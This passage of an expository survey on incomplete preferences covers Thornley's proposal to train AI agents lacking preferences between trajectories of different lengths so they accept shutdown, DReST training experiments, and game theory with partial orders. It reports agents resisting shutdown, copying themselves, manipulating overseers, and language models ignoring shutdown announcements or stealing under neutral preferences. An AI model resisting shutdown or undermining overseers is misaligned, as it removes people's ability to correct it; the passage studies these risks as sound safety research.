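Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responded by treating the first swap as a gamble. If there is a 30 percent chance that a pepperoni offer will follow, and the pair would accept it, then swapping mushroom for anchovy raises David's expected utility from 1 to 2.7 and lowers John's from 2 to 1.6. The pair has a gap between swapping and staying, so neither choice is dominated.

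This works for a single decision, but not for the series of 120 evenings. Refusing anchovy on the mushroom evenings and pepperoni on the anchovy evenings is a dominated policy, although each refusal is harmless by itself. To avoid it, the agent has to choose a policy for the whole series before it knows which kind of evening each will be. It can do so without acting against its preferences, as Thornley's reply requires. But as with any choices planned together, its behaviour will then come close to maximizing a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about the behaviour to expect, even though the agent need not change its preferences to behave that way.

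Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer might improve a shortsighted agent by filling its gaps. That is a weaker claim than the traditional coherence argument, which predicts that capable agents will correct themselves. A designer who wanted the gaps could also leave them in. And filling them does not always help. Suppose a shortsighted agent is equally likely to face either of these trees:

| | Take now | Or move on and choose between |
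|---|---|---|
| First tree | A | B and A+ |
| Second tree | B | A and B+ |

The agent misses a better outcome in the first tree when it picks A over B, and in the second when it picks B over A. If it picks A with probability p, its total probability of missing a better outcome is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so committing the agent to A or to B makes no difference.

This result assumes that the agent picks between A and B the same way in both trees. A committee with vetoes that starts with A in the first tree and B in the second would keep its starting option in both. If it committed to ranking A+ above B and B above A, it would get A+ in the first tree and still have B in the second. Filling the gaps helps the committee but not the agent that picks at random, which supports Thornley's view that the damage comes from how an agent handles its gaps.

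Thornley also concedes that even if the contract argument fails, an agent may have nothing against filling its gaps, and may let them close by accident or through further training. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to protect this preference, because losing it could lead the agent to choose B over A later. An agent with a gap between A and B has no such reason, because if it came to prefer A, it would choose A, which it does not now consider worse than B. Thornley has considered training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but would not want to rely on it.

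### Trammelling

Rules that protect an agent from dominated plans may also gradually restrict its choices. Suppose an agent turns down A+ for B and is later unexpectedly offered A in exchange for B. Under the Caprice Rule it must keep B, even though it does not rank A and B, because it has already turned down something better than A. Trammelling is the worry that enough experiences like this would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley grants that the rule has this tendency but notes that the agent would first have to face a wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

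In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen first considers an agent that knows its whole decision tree and so chooses among plans. In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that the agent's later choices do not reduce the set of plans it could permissibly have chosen. The argument uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent actually makes.

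Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. This does not show that the mule prefers that one, since it could just as well have set off towards the other.

A critic pointed to the single-sweetening tree, where an agent that looks ahead will reliably pass up A for a path that may end in B, because that path could also lead to A+. Petersen replied that B and A+ are both still permissible, so the agent has no reason to favour one over the other. The reply seems correct, since the agent rejects A because A+ is available, and it already preferred A+ to A.

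### Choices the agent did not foresee

That argument does not cover agents that discover choices they had never considered. For these agents, Petersen uses the extended version of Dynamic Strong Maximality. If the newly discovered choices bring no new outcomes, the agent remains as free to choose as it was. New outcomes can force it to make a particular choice, as the offer of A does after the agent has turned down A+.

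Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes such that it can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the rule leaves the agent free to choose at least one option from each class, however many choices it faces. The rule can exclude an option only because of a better one, and no option is better than the best in its class. The proof assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events, though Petersen suspects that including them would not change the main conclusions.

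The theorem's guarantee can cover only a small share of an agent's gaps. Suppose a person could receive job offers in law, music and teaching, at ten possible salaries each. She ranks offers by salary within a career but cannot rank any two offers from different careers. She therefore has 300 gaps, or pairs of offers she cannot rank, and the guarantee covers only the three between the best-paid jobs in each career. If she turns down a well-paid law job for a music job, she must also refuse to leave music for any law job that pays less than the one she turned down. The offers she has turned down determine how many of the other 297 gaps still affect her choices.

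Many ordinary preferences do not divide into such classes. John and David can rank sausage against both mushroom and anchovy, but cannot rank mushroom against anchovy. Likewise, if the egg plus a million dollars is better than the album, the agent can rank it against the egg and against the album, but cannot rank the egg against the album. The theorem about classes does not cover these cases. A related result does not need classes, but it applies only to options that the agent cannot rank against each other and to which it prefers nothing else. It does not apply to mushroom and anchovy, because John and David prefer sausage to both.

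The theorem fits some artificial agents better. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Options of the same length then form a class, and the agent remains free to choose the best option from any class.

### Whether all the completion happens at the start

Wentworth objected that Petersen's account "frontloads all the trammelling", meaning that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Suppose one plan leads to a person pressing the agent's off switch and another does not. Safety depends on whether the agent will work to bring about one of these results and stop people from changing it, and the fact that it could have chosen the other plan does little to reduce that risk.

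Petersen answered that what the agent was permitted to choose is evidence about its preferences. If the agent picks B from a menu of A+, A and B, it might pick A+ from the same menu next time, so an observer who concluded that it prefers B would make false predictions. If the agent prefers neither of two outcomes, it has no reason to make one more likely and the other less likely.

As a clearer test, Wentworth then suggested asking whether the agent would ever spend resources to move between outcomes it cannot rank. Suppose the agent knows from the start that someone will swap its album for the egg unless it pays a dollar. It can end up with the album minus a dollar or with the egg, and it ranks neither above the other. Dynamic Strong Maximality therefore allows the agent to pay to keep the album, as Wentworth says, but does not require it to, as Petersen says. Petersen agrees that this freedom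 is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal for that.

### Behaving as if preferences were complete

An agent's preferences may have gaps even if some utility function fits everything it does. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that avoiding dominated plans gives an agent very little guidance on how to decide. Arguments based on dominated plans show at most that one can model a successful agent as if it had precise probabilities and a single utility function. They don't show that the agent must decide by using such numbers, or which numbers it should use. A person could start with a range of probabilities, discard the plans that Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids, and choose among the rest by some other standard, such as respect for moral rules. An observer might then find a utility function that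 fits the choice, even though the person didn't use it to choose.

Such a function may also fail to predict what the agent does next. For example, an agent with gaps might swap A for B, later swap B for A, and then refuse to swap A for B+. If its preferences were complete and stable, the first two swaps would show that it was indifferent between A and B, so it would have accepted B+.

Planning can nevertheless lead to definite preferences about what to do when information arrives. Suppose a donor cannot tell whether a charity does more good than harm, and has no preference between giving it $1,000 and giving it nothing. She can also read a report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, then give $2,000 if it is favourable and nothing if it is not. Her expected donation is still $1,000, but she gives only when the evidence is better. If she regards a favourable report as good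 news on every weighting she takes seriously, she should prefer this plan to giving $1,000 whatever the report says, even if she still has no preference between giving and not giving.

Another argument for expecting complete preferences is that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build an equally capable agent with complete ones, which would often be simpler. This may affect what developers build, but it does not give an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them.

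A fitted utility function also explains less if it can assign utilities to whole histories, including the agent's own actions, because some such function fits any behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else. In May 2026, a critic of the coherence argument added that useful agents can have utility functions that make them safe. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack the game. So even if advanced agents will act as utility maximizers, it does not follow that they will seek resources or resist control. The critic thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of agent are easiest to train, which ones companies will want to deploy, and whether limits on their behaviour will last once AI systems do AI research.

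## Training artificial agents to lack certain preferences

Thornley proposes giving artificial agents preferential gaps so that they will not resist shutdown. An agent can usually achieve more by staying on, so a capable one might hide its misbehaviour, copy itself to another server or manipulate the people in charge of it. An agent that wants to shut down early is also a problem, because it could misbehave to get itself shut down. The aim is an agent that would give up nothing to delay or hasten its shutdown but otherwise pursues its goals well.

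Thornley shows in *The Shutdown Problem* that complete preferences make it hard for an agent not to care when it shuts down. In one example, an agent that earns money for its user prefers a long run that earns $3 to an equally long run that earns $2, and prefers that to one that earns $1. If its preferences are complete and it has no preference between a shorter run and the long $2 run, it is indifferent between them. It must then prefer the long $3 run to the short one, and the short one to the long $1 run. It can lack a preference between the short run and at most one of the long runs, so in nearly every comparison it cares when it shuts down. If the agent instead had a preferential gap between the short run and the long $2 run, it would still lack a preference when the long run earned $1 or $3.

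### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, made up of the states it passes through and the actions it takes before shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

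These gaps are wider than the one between the egg and the album. Adding a million dollars to the egg would settle that choice, but no improvement to a trajectory makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length. POST also leaves open what the agent wants among trajectories of the same length, which could be paperclips or money for its user. Thornley sees this as the main advantage. Developers may fail to give an agent the right goals, but POST may be easier to train because it is simple, and it could serve as a backup.

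"Preference" here describes only behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and has no preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would resist shutdown about half the time, because in the real world no action fixes the length of a trajectory for certain. Early shutdown might be 1 percent likely if the agent resists and 99 percent likely if it doesn't, but both lengths are possible in each case. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give some chance to exactly the same lengths. He argues that a competent agent's options are always same-length lotteries, because an agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that judgement in light of later evidence.

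### From gaps to neutrality

POST does not say how the agent compares lotteries over trajectories. Thornley first extends it to the claim that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One can train this directly or derive it from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance, from Lederman's puzzle, which bars a preference between two lotteries when the agent has none between their outcomes.
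- Acyclicity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Non-Arbitrariness: if it has a preference between any two lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, then it also prefers one prospect to another whenever the first is sufficiently likely to turn out better and cannot turn out worse.

Negative Dominance rules out preferences between lotteries with no length in common. The other two conditions rule them out for partial overlaps, because such a preference would lead to a cycle. In this table the three states are equally likely, and each entry gives the money earned and the length of the trajectory:

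| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each prospect gives a better outcome than the next in two of the three states, and in the third state their outcomes are unranked. F compares with A in the same way. If a two-thirds chance of a better outcome is enough for a preference, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and so on up to F, and also prefers F to A. Larger tables produce the same kind of cycle for higher thresholds.

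The next step uses a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. You would not bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between what it gets at one length and what it gets at another will not give anything up to make either length more likely. Under the resulting principle, Neutrality, an agent choosing between two same-length lotteries chooses the first if it is at least as good as the second at every length and better at some length.

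Thornley illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 |

Resisting shutdown yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it gets one more paperclip that way at either length. If the agent also chooses only maximal options, it never resists in situations like this one, where resisting would get it less at each length. Thornley thinks nearly all situations are like this, since an agent that uses time or energy to resist cannot also use it to pursue its goals.

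### Neutrality+

Neutrality alone does not tell an agent whether to invest. Suppose one action adds $1 to the user's account now and nothing later, while another adds nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second is better if it comes late. Neutrality+ settles such cases by adding up the utilities at each length and ignoring how likely each length is. The agent chooses X over Y if they are same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths and

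Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X gives the agent if its trajectory has length l, and u_l is its utility function for that length. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

To derive this from Neutrality, Thornley adds four assumptions:

- The agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each length has its own utility function.
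- The utility functions share a scale. If a gain at one length is as large as a gain at another, the agent is indifferent between two even lotteries over those lengths that differ only in which length gets the gain. Developers can set this scale in training.
- Weak preference is transitive.
- Mixing a third lottery into two others in equal proportion preserves indifference between them, and creates none, provided that the two give each length the same probability.

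The investment example illustrates the proof. Investing has utilities (0, 3) at the two lengths, and taking the money now has utilities (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to an even lottery over the two lengths with utilities (0, 2.5). It is indifferent between that lottery and one with utilities (1.2, 1.3), because the utilities have the same total. By Neutrality again, it prefers (1.2, 1.3) to (1, 1). By transitivity, it must therefore prefer investing to taking the money now.

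The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down. It need not believe this, because it does not care how likely each length is. It can also rank every pair of same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths. So if Thornley is right that a deployed agent faces only such options, its preferences will have no gaps among them. The gaps matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths.

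### Remaining reasons to resist

Neutral agents violate independence, so no set of utility functions can represent their preferences over all lotteries. They may therefore want to commit in advance to something they would not choose later. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will make either nothing or $3 in its last period, depending on a coin toss. It can build a robot that will prevent early shutdown only if the prospects turn out good. The robot would leave average earnings at $2 if shutdown comes early and raise them from $2.50 to about $3.33 if it comes late, because the good outcome would then make up more of the late cases. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. An agent that follows Neutrality+ with equal weights on the two lengths would pay up to about 42 cents for it. Thornley relies on people making such commitments costly, and expects an agent that makes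 one anyway to choose the cheapest way, which would probably be easy to notice.

An agent that resists shutdown and survives may also take its survival as evidence that it is powerful. If it would then conclude that it can make ten more paperclips, resisting may look better at the longer trajectory length. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort to resist and would probably fail. This reply is less reassuring than the basic argument because it depends on what the agent infers about itself.

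### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, tends not to produce the required gaps in preference. If the agent always knows what state it is in, some policy that never randomizes earns the highest possible reward. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore reward varied choices while hiding its earlier choices from the agent, a method they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

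1. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment. It cannot observe or remember which episode it is in or which lengths it has already chosen.
2. In each episode it collects coins. The reward for each coin is its value c divided by m, the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose.
3. The training program multiplies this reward by a factor that falls each time the agent repeats a length. In episode i, the full reward for a coin is λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available.

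With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the factors are:

| Lengths chosen so far | Factor for a short episode | Factor for a long episode |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| short | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| short, short | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| short, long | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the series has two episodes and the agent collects everything it can in each. If it always chooses the same length, it earns about 1.95. Choosing each length once would earn 2.05, but the agent cannot plan to do this because it cannot tell the episodes apart. It can only pick a probability for each length and use the same probabilities in both episodes. Setting each probability to one half gives the highest chance of two different lengths, and an average reward of just over 2.00.

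Dividing by m means the best long episode earns no more reward than the best short one, so the agent gains nothing by favouring the length with more coins. It still loses reward if it misses coins at the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one episode, every policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

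### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST on simple agents in small grids containing coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example the episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the best coin it can reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one. They use two measures:

- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose.
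- Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths it runs from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses each half the time.

According to the May 2026 version of the paper, the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. They learned to collect coins effectively without needing many more episodes than agents with an ordinary reward. But these results did not show that agents would behave the same way in grids they had never seen.

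Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids for 100 million steps, using two standard algorithms called PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 others with higher coin values. These results come from the paper's first version, dated April 2026:

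| Agent | Reward | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 percent of the time, so the PPO and A2C agents were some way from an even split. Surprisingly, they were more useful on new grids than agents with the ordinary reward, even though those agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomizing keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely. The language model took much longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

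### Whether random choice shows a gap

Choosing at random might show only indifference, not a preferential gap. The sweetening test can distinguish the two, and the language-model experiment comes close to applying it. In the test prompts, the short option was worth between 30 and 50 and the long option was worth more, up to 55. A model that was indifferent between 30 now and 40 later would prefer 41 later to 30 now. The fine-tuned model instead randomized almost evenly between the short and long options across prompts with different values, while always taking the better coin at the length it chose. This behaviour meets Thornley's behavioural definition of a preferential gap.

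The definition doesn't cover why the agent randomizes. A gap in its preferences gives an agent no reason by itself to randomize, whereas DReST rewards it for varying the length. An agent that had simply learned to seek DReST reward would behave the same way in these tests, although its preferences would be complete. The difference would matter outside the tests, because an agent with a real gap would give up nothing to change its chance of early shutdown, while one that valued a balance of lengths might give something up to keep that chance near one half. The behavioural definition is therefore enough to describe what the agent did in training, but not to predict that it will be neutral later.

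A further test by Cullen and colleagues, using 100 prompts, gives reason for caution. In each prompt, a model could earn more by influencing a human overseer, but doing so reduced oversight. The alternative kept the overseer in place and paid more for the length of trajectory it led to. Models trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time, and models trained with DReST did so 47 percent of the time. The reduction is large, but Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent will reliably leave the overseer alone when resistance is costly. The DReST result looks more like random choice between two lengths. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents that satisfy POST also satisfy Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain, which the safety argument requires.

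### What neutrality costs

An agent can score perfectly on usefulness while missing most of the coins, because the measure compares it only with agents that chose the same episode length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this comparison hides a high "safety tax". If a short episode offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4, an agent that always chooses the long episode collects 4, while one that randomizes evenly collects 3 on average. If the long episode offered 1,000, the randomizing agent would still choose the short one half the time.

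Thorstad compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he does not pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already considered a similar case before this criticism, and argued that such reasoning fails only because the person prefers staying out of trouble. The agent has no such preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But the user may well care how long the agent keeps working, so Thornley's argument does not remove the drawback for the user.

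Part of Thorstad's example concerns training environments in which the agent controls exactly how long it runs. Under Neutrality+, an agent uncertain how long it will run would not randomize between stopping and continuing, and it could make long-term investments. But it would still be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn the user $1 honestly or steal $2, and either way it earns another $100 if it keeps running. The chance of early shutdown is 1 percent if it works honestly and 99 percent if it steals. The agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, even though honest work would earn the user $100 on average and theft only $3.

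Thornley accepts this drawback and proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to avoid theft. Repeated corrections could remove much of the recklessness, provided that people can tolerate the early mistakes. They may be able to tolerate the theft of $2, but not everything a capable agent might do.

Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks existing arguments fail to show that such resistance is likely, at least the kind that would lead to catastrophe. An agent that would rather keep running may still stop when asked, just as a dog may drop something foul on command even though it would rather eat it. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would do harm.

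Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen language models kept working through an announced shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent or less in two models but only to 72 percent in the third, Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results suggest that clear instructions often work. But Thornley intends POST for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and such agents may ignore instructions.

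### Learning from people who cannot rank the options

Gaps in people's preferences matter to AI safety too, because developers use those preferences to train AI systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses an assistance game to study this problem. In the game, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility function without knowing what that function is.

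1. The human's choices between options tell the robot something about her utility.
2. The robot may carry out a new action, do nothing or defer to the human.
3. If it defers, she either lets it carry out the action or switches it off.

If the human is fully rational, the robot always does at least as well by deferring, since she will stop the action exactly when it is worse than doing nothing. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the paper proves that the robot will stay under her supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty.

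Suppose a robot can either act at once or defer to a human. The action has a 75 percent chance of being worth 4 to her and a 25 percent chance of being worth −8, and she misjudges it a fifth of the time. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and deferring is worth 2. If the robot treated the more likely value, 4, as certain, it would expect 4 from acting and only 3.2 from deferring, so it would act without asking.

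This makes forced choices in preference data a safety problem as well as a source of misleading rankings. Someone who cannot rank two answers from a language model may reverse her choice when asked again. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the reversal as a mistake, and so has less reason to defer to her.

The usual statistical model has a related flaw. It gives each option a single utility plus random noise, so it treats two options that a person chooses equally often as nearly equal in value. In the egg and album example, it would predict that a large enough improvement to the egg shifts the person's choices between egg and album as much as it would between the improved egg and the original. If she has a gap between the egg and the album, her choices may stay evenly split. The paper instead proposes letting people keep more than one option and learning several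 utility functions from their answers. In a simulation with two hidden functions, 100 such choices were enough to recover both, apart from differences that don't affect the choices.

For shutdown itself, the paper relies on a strict priority order instead of gaps in the robot's preferences. The robot ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above any gain on its task, which violates the continuity axiom. This order avoids the recklessness of neutral agents, but the robot must have learned the right priority, whereas POST is meant to work even if the agent has learned the wrong goals.

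### Whether language models already have complete preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively and with fewer cycles, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. By Thornley's behavioural definition, decisive choices are evidence of complete preferences. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so a model that had a preferential gap between them and always resolved it the same way would also look decisive. A sweetening test would be more informative, because it would improve the outcome the model rejected and check whether the model's choice changes as it would under a complete ranking.

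## Nash equilibrium with partially ordered outcomes

In a normal-form game, each player chooses a strategy without seeing what the others choose, and the choices together determine the outcome. Game theorists usually give each player a utility for every outcome, but no single utility function describes a player with preferential gaps like the one between the egg and the album. A game with incomplete preferences therefore consists of:

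- a set of players
- a set of strategies for each player
- for each player, a weak preference relation over strategy profiles (combinations of one strategy per player) that is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player has a reason to change her strategy alone. Two definitions make this precise. In the first, no player strictly prefers any outcome she could get by changing only her own strategy. In the second, each player's strategy is a best reply, meaning that she weakly prefers it to all her alternatives given the others' strategies. The two definitions are equivalent when preferences are complete, but the second is stronger when they are incomplete.

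### No better deviation, or a best reply

In the following game, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. Player 1 scores outcomes on two scales, and prefers one outcome to another only if the first does at least as well on both scales and better on one. Player 2 has an ordinary numerical payoff, shown after the semicolon.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (3, 0); 0 | (1, 1); 1 |
| B | (0, 3); 1 | (0, 0); 0 |

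At TL, player 2 would rather switch to R. At BR, each player would rather switch. At TR, each player would lose by switching. At BL, player 2 would lose by switching, and player 1 could switch to get (3, 0) instead of (0, 3) but does not rank the two. So TR and BL are both equilibria if equilibrium requires only that no player strictly prefers to deviate. If every strategy must be a best reply, only TR is an equilibrium.

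The best-reply definition is too demanding for general use. In a game with one player, who chooses between the egg and the album, neither choice is a best reply. If her preferences satisfy independence, no lottery between them is one either, so the game has no equilibrium. Under the other definition, both choices are equilibria, just as both are maximal options on a menu. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, uses this permissive definition. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) applies it to players with partial rankings of logically specified goals.

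The term "strict equilibrium" changes its meaning when preferences are incomplete. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, call an equilibrium strict if no player can switch to another strategy that gives her an outcome she weakly prefers. With complete preferences, this means that every player strictly prefers her own strategy to the alternatives. With incomplete preferences it does not, since BL is strict by this definition although player 1 does not prefer it to TL.

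### Shapley's games with vector payoffs

Lloyd Shapley studied equilibria of this kind decades before Bade. *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley, 1956) considers payoffs that list amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, whose relative values are unknown. The journal version of the same title (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) adds a note by Fred Rigby explaining that his operations research group had met the problem while analysing a combat situation that mainly involved moving forces and preventing such movement.

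In Shapley's games, one player wants every component of the payoff to be higher and the other wants every component lower. Both can randomize among their pure strategies (that is, use mixed strategies), and both treat a lottery over payoffs as equivalent to its average. Shapley defined two kinds of equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, neither player can improve one component without worsening another. In a weak equilibrium, which includes every strong one, neither can improve all the components at once.

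To find these equilibria, one assigns each player a weight for each payoff component and adds up the weighted payoffs to get an ordinary numerical game. Shapley proved that the strong equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the numerical games in which all weights are positive. For weak equilibria, some weights can be zero, but each player must have at least one positive weight. The two players may need different weights, so the numerical game need not be zero-sum even though the players' aims are directly opposed.

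For one direction of the proof, if a player could improve one component without worsening another, the positively weighted sum of the components would rise, so the profile would not be an equilibrium of the numerical game. For the other direction, the average payoffs a player can reach by randomizing against the opponent's fixed strategy form a convex set, and at an equilibrium this set contains no improvement on the current payoff. The weights then come from a separating surface, as in the proof of the multi-utility theorem.

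The argument for strong equilibria also uses the fact that a player's set has flat sides when the player has finitely many pure strategies. If the set were a disc, the only line touching it at its highest point would be horizontal, so the horizontal component would get zero weight.

Shapley noted that a similar result holds when the players' aims are not opposed, but he thought the case for noncooperative equilibrium was weaker in such games. Roemer (2005), in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, extends the concept to general games and interprets the players as organizations. Player 1 in the example could be a company with two departments, each of which cares about a different scale. At BL, the department that cares about the second scale would veto a switch to T.

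### Why finite games have an equilibrium

Shapley's method also shows that every finite game with vector payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Any choice of positive weights for each player turns the game into one with numerical payoffs. By Nash's theorem, that game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) points out that Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies.

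Proving that an equilibrium exists does not require a full description of the players' preferences. If those preferences meet Aumann's conditions, one of his one-way utilities for each player is enough, because at any equilibrium of the resulting numerical game, no player has a deviation they strictly prefer.

### Bade's theorem

Bade's theorem drops the numbers altogether. Let G be a game whose players have transitive preferences, and let G′ be a completion of G, which means a game with the same players and strategies in which each player's preferences are a completion of her preferences in G. If N(G) is the set of Nash equilibria of G, then

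N(G) = ⋃ N(G′),

where the union runs over all completions of G. Every equilibrium of a completed game is an equilibrium of the original, because completions keep strict preferences. If a player strictly preferred a deviation in G, she would strictly prefer it in G′ too.

The converse requires a completion that makes a given equilibrium s of G an equilibrium again:

1. Take one player and consider all the profiles she could reach from s by changing only her own strategy. She strictly prefers none of them to s.
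2. Add to her preferences that s is at least as good as each of these profiles.
3. This cannot create a cycle that contains a strict preference. A new cycle would have to go from s to one of these profiles, t, and return through her original preferences. By transitivity she would weakly prefer t to s. Since she does not strictly prefer it, t and s are tied, and so is everything between them in the cycle.
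4. Her extended preferences are therefore Suzumura consistent, so they have a completion. Doing the same for every player gives a completed game in which s is an equilibrium.

Bade's result can fail when preferences are not transitive. The teacher described by Richard Bradley ranks Ann above Bob and ties Bob with Carol, but does not rank Ann against Carol. The teacher ranks nobody strictly above Carol, yet every completion ranks Ann above her. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos 2017) does, however, extend Bade's result to some preferences that are not transitive.

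Completions also connect the two definitions of equilibrium. A profile has no strictly preferred deviation if and only if it is an equilibrium of at least one completion. Every player's strategy is a best reply if and only if the profile is an equilibrium of every completion, because if a player could not rank the profile against some deviation, at least one completion would rank the deviation higher.

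### Weights and mixtures in the example

Suppose player 1 puts weight w on the first scale and 1 − w on the second, where w is between 0 and 1. The outcomes TL, BL, TR and BR are then worth 3w, 3(1 − w), 1 and 0 to player 1. TR is an equilibrium for every w. BL is an equilibrium only if 3(1 − w) is at least 3w, which means w is at most 1/2. When w is above 1/2, T is better than B in both columns, and TR is the only equilibrium.

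When w is below 1/2, there is also a mixed equilibrium. Player 2 randomizes only if L and R are equally good, which requires player 1 to choose T half the time. Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses L. Player 1 randomizes only if

3wq + (1 − q) = 3(1 − w)q, which gives q = 1/(4 − 6w).

| Weight on the first scale | Pure equilibria | Chance of L in the mixed equilibrium | Player 1's average on each scale |
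|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | TR, BL | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 1/3 | TR, BL | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | TR, BL | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 0.45 | TR, BL | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| 0.7 | TR | none | – |

Changing player 1's weight affects player 2's behaviour but not player 1's. As w rises, B's advantage over T in column L shrinks, so player 2 must choose L more often to keep player 1 indifferent. At w = 1/2, player 2 always chooses L, and player 1 may choose T with any probability up to one half.

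One can check these results without weights. Against a given q, T gives player 1 an average of (1 + 2q, 1 − q) and B gives (0, 3q). T always does better on the first scale, and B does better on the second when q is above 1/4. Player 1 then cannot rank T and B and may mix them in any proportion. The mixed equilibria in which T has probability one half therefore cover every q above 1/4, exactly the values the formula gives for weights above 0 and up to 1/2. At q = 1/4, T is better on the first scale and equal on the second, so mixing is only a weak equilibrium in Shapley's sense, corresponding to a weight of zero on the first scale.

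### Pure equilibria that weighted sums miss

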